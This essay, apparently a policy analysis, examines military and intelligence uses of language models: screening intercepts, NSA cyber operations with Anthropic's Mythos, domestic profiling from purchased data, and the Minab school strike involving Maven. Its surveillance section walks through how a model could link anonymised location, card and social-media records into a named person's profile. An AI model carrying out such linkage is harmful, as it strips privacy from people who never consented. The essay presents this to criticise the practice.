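The best argument for using language models in intelligence analysis is that much of the material would otherwise go unread. By July 2024 the Israeli military stored more than 13.6 petabytes of data on Microsoft's servers, about 350 times the memory needed to store every book in the Library of Congress. No staff of linguists could work through a collection of that size, and analysts can't act on a warning in a call that nobody translates. Human translators also make mistakes and get tired. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official now at the University of Oxford,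 told +972 Magazine that an analyst with such a tool might detect threats that people would miss, but warned that the tool might also draw false connections.

Screening a whole population with a model produces many false connections. Suppose a model screens the messages of a million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and it flags 99 of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The list would have about 10,100 names, of which roughly one in 100 would be an attacker's. It would be useful for deciding whose messages a linguist should read next, but very weak grounds for an arrest.

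People may act on a model's warning even when they have reason to doubt it. An analyst who dismisses a warning that turns out to be true can expect blame, while few people ever learn that a warning was false. This adds a personal motive to automation bias. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that some people might be afraid to go against the machine and be wrong.

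When something goes wrong, it is hard to find out whether a model contributed, because analysts combine its output with informants' reports and other intelligence. After an Israeli strike in Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother in November 2023, the Israeli military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Such questions would be easier to answer if analysts kept the original recording attached to every claim and marked which sentences a model wrote, but an investigator would also need access to classified files.

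The consequences also depend on how much power a state has over the people it listens to. A diplomat in a distant capital may lose a secret if a foreign agency intercepts a call, but a Palestinian in the West Bank may be detained for six months, because the army that listens can also make arrests. A contract that simply permits "foreign intelligence" does not distinguish between these situations.

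### Cyber operations and the Mythos model

As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The two uses the company refused to allow were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

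In cyber operations, defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them, while attackers use weaknesses in someone else's systems to spy or cause disruption. Both require much the same skill, so a model that is good at one is likely to be useful for the other.

Anthropic announced such a model, Mythos, on 7 April 2026 and presented it as a tool for defence. A month earlier, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security. Agencies still wanted Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing it outside the company and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Two days later, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using a preview version.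 Reuters could not immediately verify this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

The NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's systems, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June the Financial Times reported that the agency had turned to offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency to help. The newspaper's sources did not know whether those engineers assisted in active operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). TechRepublic said the agency was only exploring offensive use, so the public evidence does not show that it has attacked anyone with the model. If the engineers were there, Anthropic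 probably saw more of this work than it could see of Claude's use on other Pentagon networks.

Defensive uses have more official support. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). CISA, the government's civilian cyber agency, was reportedly using it to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

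In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the preview version was probably not affected. The district court said the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Cyber operations drew less dispute partly because Anthropic's policy already allowed the use the Pentagon wanted. Defensive work also has few opponents, since almost everyone benefits when a government repairs its own software. Supporters of offensive work argue that rivals will use similar models, so the United States should gain an early lead. Most intrusions into foreign networks kill nobody, and states have long spied on each other. Secrecy probably also limits dispute, because the public rarely learns of failed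 operations.

Cyber operations can be risky even when there is little debate about them. An agent that enters the wrong network could disrupt a hospital or appear to be attacking a neutral country, whose government would have to decide how to respond before anyone could explain the mistake. Agents that succeed in finding flaws in widely used software create a different problem. An agency can report a flaw to the software's maker, who will repair it, or keep it secret for use against foreign networks, which leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including people at home. Agencies will face this choice more often as models improve. Better models also weaken the case for secrecy, because a rival with a similar model may soon find the same flaw.

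## Surveillance of a country's own citizens

One of Anthropic's two red lines is a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. The company's chief executive defended it publicly on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His example was data that the government can buy without a warrant, such as records of people's movements and web browsing.

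### From bought records to a profile

Apps, websites and credit bureaus collect data about the people who use them, and data brokers combine it and sell it to buyers that include US agencies. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology in support of Anthropic, lists several military purchases. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from US smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that shows the tracked phones inside any area a user draws on a map and where else each phone has been. Several Pentagon agencies, including the NSA, bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

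Suppose an agency holds three sets of records about a port city. The first shows the movements of a million phones, each with a code instead of a name. The second lists card purchases, also without names. The third contains public social media posts, many under invented names.

A language model can combine scattered records about a citizen into a paragraph with her name, address, employer, probable pregnancy, union activity and political views. For example, location data show a phone at a house on Cedar Street at night and at a shipyard on weekdays. Property records give the homeowner's surname, and the shipyard's newsletter mentions a welder called Dana with the same surname, so the phone is probably hers. It was in a pharmacy at the exact times of three purchases on one card, so the card, which was used to buy prenatal vitamins, is probably hers too. Posts from an anonymous account complain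 about the shipyard's night shifts, criticise the president and say that the writer will speak at Saturday's union meeting. Dana's phone was at the union hall that Saturday, so the account may be hers.

An analyst could do all this by hand for one phone in perhaps a working day. A million phones would take one person about 4,000 years, so no agency would try. A language model can repeat the steps for every phone, limited mainly by the cost of computing.

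Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by an author from the Brennan Center, explains that agencies' older tools typically linked datasets through a shared identifier, such as a phone number, after analysts had sorted the material into categories. Language models can work directly from posts and transcripts, and can recognise people by what they write and how they write it. In studies the article cites, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some interview participants even after researchers had removed identifying details. An analyst can also search by trait instead of by person, for example by asking a model who in the city is likely to join a protest.

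Any of the links in Dana's profile could be wrong. Her sister may have borrowed the card, or a colleague may run the anonymous account. If each of the three links (phone to name, card to phone, account to phone) is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, about 14% of profiles will contain at least one wrong link. For a million phones, that is roughly 143,000 people, and few of them would find out. Such errors can lead to wrongful arrests. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 publicly known cases in the United States from police use of face recognition, a different kind of AI.

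The two groups document the Pentagon's data purchases in detail, along with the use of AI in immigration enforcement and at the border. They do not give a case of the Pentagon using a language model to profile Americans in bulk. The evidence shows that the military has bought data that could be used for such profiling and that models are capable of it, but not that anyone has used a model to profile Americans with that data.

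### What the law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that this protection does not cover some records that people share with a third party, such as a bank or phone company. It has since narrowed that exception. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it ruled that police also conduct a search when they get a few hours of location history from a technology company, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

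In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over the data. Neither ruling settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). The Pentagon maintains that no warrant is needed. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, has described other arguments for this view, including that a broker may consent to the sale without asking the person the data is about.

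Federal statutes leave a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain records from communications and computing services, but it does not apply to brokers. The Pentagon maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which regulates several kinds of surveillance, does not cover data purchases either. In 2015 Congress banned bulk collection of domestic data under FISA, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of almost every phone call in the country. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* that purchases from brokers undermine this ban.

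The agencies' own rules give them wide discretion. A 2016 Pentagon manual allows staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. The manual counts information for sale to the public as publicly available. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies provides extra protection for sensitive data they buy, but as Just Security explains, each agency decides which of its datasets are sensitive and which protections they need.

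The police would therefore need a warrant to get Dana's location history from her phone company, but a military agency could buy a similar history from a broker that collected it through a weather app, unless a court or Congress forbids it.

### Anthropic's argument and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic's argument rests partly on the premise that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted this premise from the record of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, it had little reason to worry about a machine reading a million people's records and drawing conclusions about each person. People's privacy depended partly on the cost of analysts' time, and no statute replaces that protection when the cost falls.

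Judges can rule only on the cases that reach them, and people rarely sue over a search they don't know about. This weakens a reply the Pentagon's defenders could make, that the courts are already adapting. They could cite *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court was concerned that location records let the government compile detailed information with little effort.

The other premise is that a model may end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Suppose a security officer asks an agent whether a contractor has debts abroad. The agent searches purchased data for the contractor's address and also returns his wife's medical purchases and his lodger's travel, so the agency now has information on two people the officer didn't ask about. Developers could reduce this risk with more reliable models, and agencies could limit what an agent may search. The problem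 of outdated law, by contrast, gets worse as models improve, because a better model can infer more from the same records.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, considers the restriction unnecessary because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Pentagon is not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security and that such surveillance is "not our business". He also found the objection hypocritical because AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. *AI's mass surveillance problem* (Axios, 2026) quotes a former Pentagon official who said the department's existing AI policy was sufficient and the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics.

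The charge of hypocrisy has some force, but AI companies cannot arrest people or put them on a watchlist. Whether mass surveillance is already illegal depends on what the term includes. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. If the term excludes purchases, Michael may well be right about the law, but his answer does not cover the practice that worried Amodei. In emails made public in the lawsuit, Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law does permit domestic surveillance (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026).

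The ACLU and CDT add that the government often decides in secret what is lawful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved an NSA programme of warrantless wiretapping. The government later justified the phone records programme by interpreting a law on records "relevant" to an investigation as covering essentially every domestic call. These are good reasons not to rely on the word "lawful" in a contract, or even on a contractual ban, because officials who interpret a statute that loosely can do the same with a contract. Senator Warren's office (2026) similarly wrote in a July letter to an AI company that terms that appear to prohibit domestic surveillance can still leave the Pentagon significant leeway.

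### What counts as "mass surveillance"?

Background checks on recruits may involve a huge number of people without raising much concern. Suppose the Army has a model read the public posts of 100,000 applicants to look for ties to violent groups. They applied for the job, so they can expect the Army to look into their past. If the model also reads the posts of their friends and relatives, with 200 contacts per applicant, it could reach up to 20 million people who did not apply.

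The American contacts of foreign targets are a harder case. Section 702 of FISA allows the NSA to collect the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. When a target corresponds with an American, the agency collects the American's messages too. There were almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, and the NSA has refused to say how many Americans' messages it collects. The government regards this collection as foreign intelligence. Anthropic may agree, since the ACLU and CDT cite a report suggesting that the company did not object to its models being used on FISA material.

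Officials can have good reasons to read these messages, because the American may be helping to plan an attack or may be its intended victim. But the FBI, which can search some of the data, has often broken the rules. The court that supervises the programme found "persistent and widespread" violations, including searches for political donors and people arrested during protests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that searching this data for Americans amounts to using a general warrant, which lets officials search without naming a particular person or place.

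Language models also weaken the existing safeguards. The search rules apply when an analyst enters an American's name or email address, and each such search leaves a record. A model searches by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organising a protest, it may find an American whose messages never contain the word "protest", even though nobody entered that person's name. Reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", but a model may be able to identify the person from the surrounding details. Software could record the model's searches and block some of them, but the current rules are written for searches in which a person chooses the terms.

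The number of people matters even less when the military monitors a protest. A commander who hears of a protest planned outside the base needs to know whether the road will stay open. The organisers' public announcement will give the time and place, and perhaps the expected turnout. A tool like Locate X could go much further by showing the tracked phones at the protest, which a model could then link to names and profiles. If 300 people came, a government lawyer could argue that monitoring them this way is not "mass" surveillance, although it is far more intrusive than reading the public posts of 100,000 recruits.

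The US military has monitored protesters before. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme with about 1,500 agents watched civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six US cities to police protests. Even if Michael is describing the Pentagon's current intentions accurately, a later official could have different intentions and would still have the data.

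A better test than the number of people is whether an official had a specific reason to look at a person before the model was used. The Army has such a reason for each applicant, but not for the applicants' relatives or for everyone at the protest. An American who writes to a foreign target is a borderline case, because the contact is some reason to look but may be as innocent as an order from a foreign shop.

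The limits also apply only to "domestic" surveillance. Neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, according to Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. International law gives foreigners little protection, because the United States has made no binding and enforceable commitment that would limit such AI surveillance (Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*).

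### Who should close the gap?

The Pentagon cannot easily argue both that a contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans is redundant and that it is a serious obstacle. If such surveillance is already illegal, the ban should hinder the Pentagon little, though the two sides might interpret it differently and staff might avoid legitimate work that comes close to the line. If the ban prohibits a lawful use that the Pentagon wants, it is not redundant.

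The Pentagon's stronger objection was that it should handle national security under laws and regulations, without a private company dictating terms (Axios, *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026). This is a reasonable principle, but following the law gives Americans little protection from a practice the law does not address.

A contractual ban on domestic surveillance gives citizens little protection. Since Anthropic cannot see what military users type, it would probably learn of a violation only through a leak, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Even then, it might be unable to act. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that the work would be so secret that the company could not mention it or challenge it in court. The ban may be useful mainly because it gives an uneasy officer or contractor a written rule to cite.

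Rosen argues that contracts are no substitute for proper governance, and Amodei himself has asked Congress to act. On 10 June 2026 he called for an end to warrantless purchases of Americans' data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill on this in 2024, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, with support from both parties. The Senate never voted on it, so its inaction is weak evidence that a majority chose to keep the purchases legal.

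Similar legislation, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. The foundation saw an opportunity because the part of FISA that contains Section 702 had expired on 12 June, and lawmakers could attach reforms to its renewal. Existing approvals allow collection to continue until about March 2027, which reduced the immediate pressure on Congress.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, bars "unlawful surveillance activities" with AI and requires agencies to respect privacy law, but it does not restrict purchases that the agencies already consider lawful. A more detailed framework was due in September. The memorandum replaced one by President Biden, and a future president could replace it too.

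Courts could rule that agencies need a warrant to buy location data, but someone would first have to show that an agency had bought data about them. The ACLU and CDT report that the government routinely disputes whether plaintiffs can show this, and invokes state secrets if they succeed.

Congress is therefore in the best position to close the gap, because a statute would bind the agencies it covers whichever company supplied the model, and would remain in force under the next president. The 2024 bill would close only part of the gap. It would require an agency to get a warrant for Dana's location history, whether the data came from her phone company or a broker, but it would not stop the agency from using a model to read her public posts and work out who wrote them.

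## Targeting support: Maven and the Minab school strike

In targeting, an incorrect record about a building can lead to a missile strike. The clearest case so far concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude when the US military used it in the war with Iran. On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Maven is a decision-support system, not a fully autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. The dispute over Minab is largely about how effective a check that approval was.

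### From an image to an approved strike

Some targets, such as a missile launcher on a truck, move or appear during the fighting. Others, such as a headquarters, are "deliberate" targets, which planners choose in advance and may keep on a list for years. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Washington Post, 2026) and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describe most of the steps that lead to a strike.

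1. A satellite or drone records an image. Maven's image-recognition software marks objects in it, such as vehicles.

2. Analysts work out what the object is and who uses it. Maven brings surveillance, sensor and intelligence data together on one screen, and Claude scans and summarises relevant documents.

3. Fixed sites go into a database that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Maven draws on this information but does not maintain it.

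4. Planners make a list of targets for the campaign. Before the Iran war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

5. Military lawyers review the list, and analysts normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

6. Maven helps to choose the weapon, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, noted. A commander approves the strike, usually a three-star general or admiral.

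7. Afterwards, AI tools help to evaluate the result, and analysts assess the damage in up to three stages.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks. A former official told The Washington Post that people have to review and approve every target. But checking whether the underlying intelligence is accurate is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. A lawyer may therefore approve a target from a file that nobody has recently compared with the place itself.

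### Image recognition and the language model

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video and other images. This older software learns from labelled pictures what a truck or a launcher looks like, then marks similar shapes in new ones. It does not use a language model. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, but the military was using it in combat well before those figures came out.

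One such case occurred in Syria in October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, a farm labourer called Barakat. He said they were on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

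Claude came later and works on text. Accounts of its part in the Iran war differ. The Decoder wrote that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US officials told the New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, carried by the Oman Observer). The Washington Post attributed the target suggestions to Maven and said that adding Claude had sped up the campaign. The 1,000 suggestions are therefore best understood as the output of the whole system, which also includes ordinary databases and ranking software.

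The officials' distinction between creating a target and identifying a point of interest may matter less than it seems. Suppose Claude summarises 40 documents about a naval compound and leaves out the one that mentions a school. Claude has not proposed a target, but the officer who reads the summary has one less reason to remove the compound from the list. Such an error is also harder to notice than one by the image software, which draws its box on a picture the analyst can see.

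### Speed, staff and the number of targets

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). By 11 March the total was 5,500, an average of about 460 a day. An Israeli official separately reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The conflict-monitoring group Airwars found that the US and Israel hit more sites in the opening days than in the first days of other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza.

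Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. Bloomberg, which investigated the Pentagon's unpublished review of the Minab strike in September 2026, reported that Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking each target.

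The best-known staffing figure comes from an earlier series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to direct artillery with about 20 people. It compares the corps's performance with that of a targeting cell of about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The reduction is large, but the 20 people were finding and assigning targets, and a smaller team has fewer people who might know that a building has changed.

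Suppose 1,000 targets need checking in one day and 20 reviewers are on duty at all times. Together they have 28,800 minutes, or about 29 minutes per target. If two people must check each target independently, each has about 14 minutes. If all 1,000 targets are approved and attacked, and 1% are wrong, the military attacks 10 wrong places that day.

The real reviewers may have had more time than this for the first day's targets, since the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before it, and later targets had to be found and checked during the fighting. Twenty-nine minutes is enough to look at a recent satellite image and search for the site on a public map, but not to read ten years of reports on a naval base.

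### The strike on 28 February

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father collected his son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later, a resident told AP (2026), which reconstructed the day from interviews, videos and satellite images.

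Missiles struck at least five buildings in the compound. Eight munitions experts who watched a video for The Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A United Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school itself.

The most carefully documented death toll is from Airwars, which spent months checking names. It identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died and another 95 to 111 were injured. Doctors at the local hospital counted at least 108 bodies on the first day but thought they had missed some. Iranian state media gave totals of about 150, then 168, and at one point at least 175. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted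 standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes to Iranian state media a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, but other outlets give 168 as the total for children and adults together.

Some of this confusion was unavoidable because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. Iran also shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, and its government used the dead in propaganda. None of the later figures changes the fact that most of the victims were young children.

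### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images show that it had its own entrances, new walls separating it from the base by about 2016, and a play area by 2017. The school could also be found by searching Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti, who cited Reuters.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times after that without updating its entry. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. An official told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

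The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. Their age cannot be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the walls and the play area. To recognize the school, someone would have had to look closely at the images, or compare them with pictures from before 2015, and ask why a naval building had sports markings in its yard.

Sources disagree on how the building was listed in the entry. One told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area and was unsure whether officials had confused it with the building. According to later accounts, the records listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

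The reviewers also had database alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's sources at CNN. The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. If the sources are right, the software was already useful in showing that the information was old, but commanders went ahead anyway.

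Another possible safeguard was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in late 2022 at the direction of Congress. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut much of its staff after he took office. Wes Bryant, who had led the center's assessments of civilian harm, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike. It linked their absence partly to the cuts.

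A former Pentagon official told AP the bombing was a natural result of these changes. The link is plausible but not certain. Bryant also said the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there, so the problem predates the cuts. The cuts removed people who were trying to fix the list, but nobody can show that those people would have reviewed this building in time.

### What part did AI play?

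Three weeks after the strike, the evidence seemed to point away from AI as the cause. Officials had told the New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States has planned for a war with Iran for decades.

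In September, a Bloomberg investigation citing people involved in the internal review reported that Maven had included the school site among the places it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the same findings as a chain running from old intelligence and a wrong classification to compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

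The two sets of accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, and the software then used it. A site that Maven has selected and ranked for the opening day may look more thoroughly checked than an entry in an old database, even if both rest on the same information. This resembles the intercepted phone call that became two reports after a model summarised it.

Strong public evidence shows that the building was a working school, that signs of this were visible years before the strike, and that more than 150 people died there. US officials confirmed to reporters that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault, and no credible evidence points to another country. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think it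 was the United States.

How the mistake happened is much less certain. The claims about the unlinked 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, Maven's recommendation and the excessive trust in it all come from anonymous sources. Their accounts are fairly consistent, and several news organisations reached similar findings. But some of the sources may have wanted to protect their own agency, and an official who blames the software or an old database shifts attention from whoever approved the strike.

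Nobody has shown whether a language model played any part. Claude may have summarised documents about the compound, or it may have processed nothing about it. Maven could have recommended the site using only its older ranking software. Settling this would require a record of which software read which files on the site, what it produced and who opened the result. That record would also show whether a model could have read the analyst's note, since a better model would have made no difference if the note was out of its reach.

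Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. His statement that he did not know is consistent with the district court's finding that the company cannot read what users type on Pentagon networks. Without that access, Anthropic could not check whether the human decision its defence relies on was made carefully.

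David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, took a similar view in October. He said AI had helped with the targeting but he believed a person made the final call. This was his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. It is very likely correct, because Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process and did not report that it ordered the attack. It is harder to say what that person knew, and a commander who had seen the old date on the record would have made a very different decision from one who saw only a ranked list.

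### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions before they strike. Just Security explained that the Revolutionary Guard's naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the legal dispute is about the school building and how carefully the attackers checked it.

In September, the fact-finding mission, a group of independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The experts considered the school building the intended point of impact and rejected the explanations that a missile had gone astray or that the school was damaged in an attack on the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

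*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". This does not mean the mission thought Americans knew they were attacking children. The experts considered the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". A person is reckless, roughly, if they know there is a serious risk and go ahead regardless. The bypassed warnings would therefore matter a great deal in a trial, if prosecutors could prove them.

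News reports disagree on which crime the mission named. AP and Anzalone say it was launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission's finding is not legally binding. The White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

The Pentagon's own findings might settle several of these points. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but the command kept it. By early July, no one had ordered the third and most thorough stage of the damage assessment. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and that more work was necessary because the failures went back years.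 Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections in November. After an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

Cohen's sources said that during the delay only a handful of officers could read what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

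### More AI as the remedy

Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The command also added more public information and tightened the review of planned targets before a strike.

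Checking the target database against public maps could have caught the Minab error. Software can compare the two for every site on a target list in a few minutes, leaving a person to examine only the mismatches, such as a site listed as a naval facility but mapped as a primary school. Public maps are useful here because they do not depend on the military's own records. A second model that only reread those records would probably repeat their mistake.

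This would not fix the official database, which Maven cannot correct, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it. A public map may also be wrong, and an enemy could label a depot as a clinic, so a flag can only be a reason to investigate. The larger problem is that the targeting platform reportedly had warnings before the strike. More warnings will help only if commanders have to respond to them. For instance, the software could block a target from being sent for approval until a named officer has explained why the old information is still good. That would slow the campaign, which commanders were reportedly trying to avoid.

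### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

The claim that officers trusted Maven too much is a claim about automation bias. Experiments have found this bias in military-style decisions, at least in simple tasks.

In a simulated drone mission described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), more than 500 participants saw a quick series of images labelled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its label, had to say which it was, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion after their first answer, and they could change their minds. The robot's disagreement was random, so it contained no information, but participants still reversed their answer in most cases when it disagreed. Accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, which is no better than chance.

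Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. In some versions of the task, participants received suggestions from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting errors.

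Neither study reproduces the conditions of a military headquarters. The participants were mostly members of the public, the images in the drone test appeared only briefly, and nobody could consult a colleague or request a new satellite image. Trained analysts should do better. But participants in the drone test had reason to doubt the robot, because it often contradicted what they had just seen. At Minab, anyone who did not know about the school had no information of their own that contradicted the recommendation.

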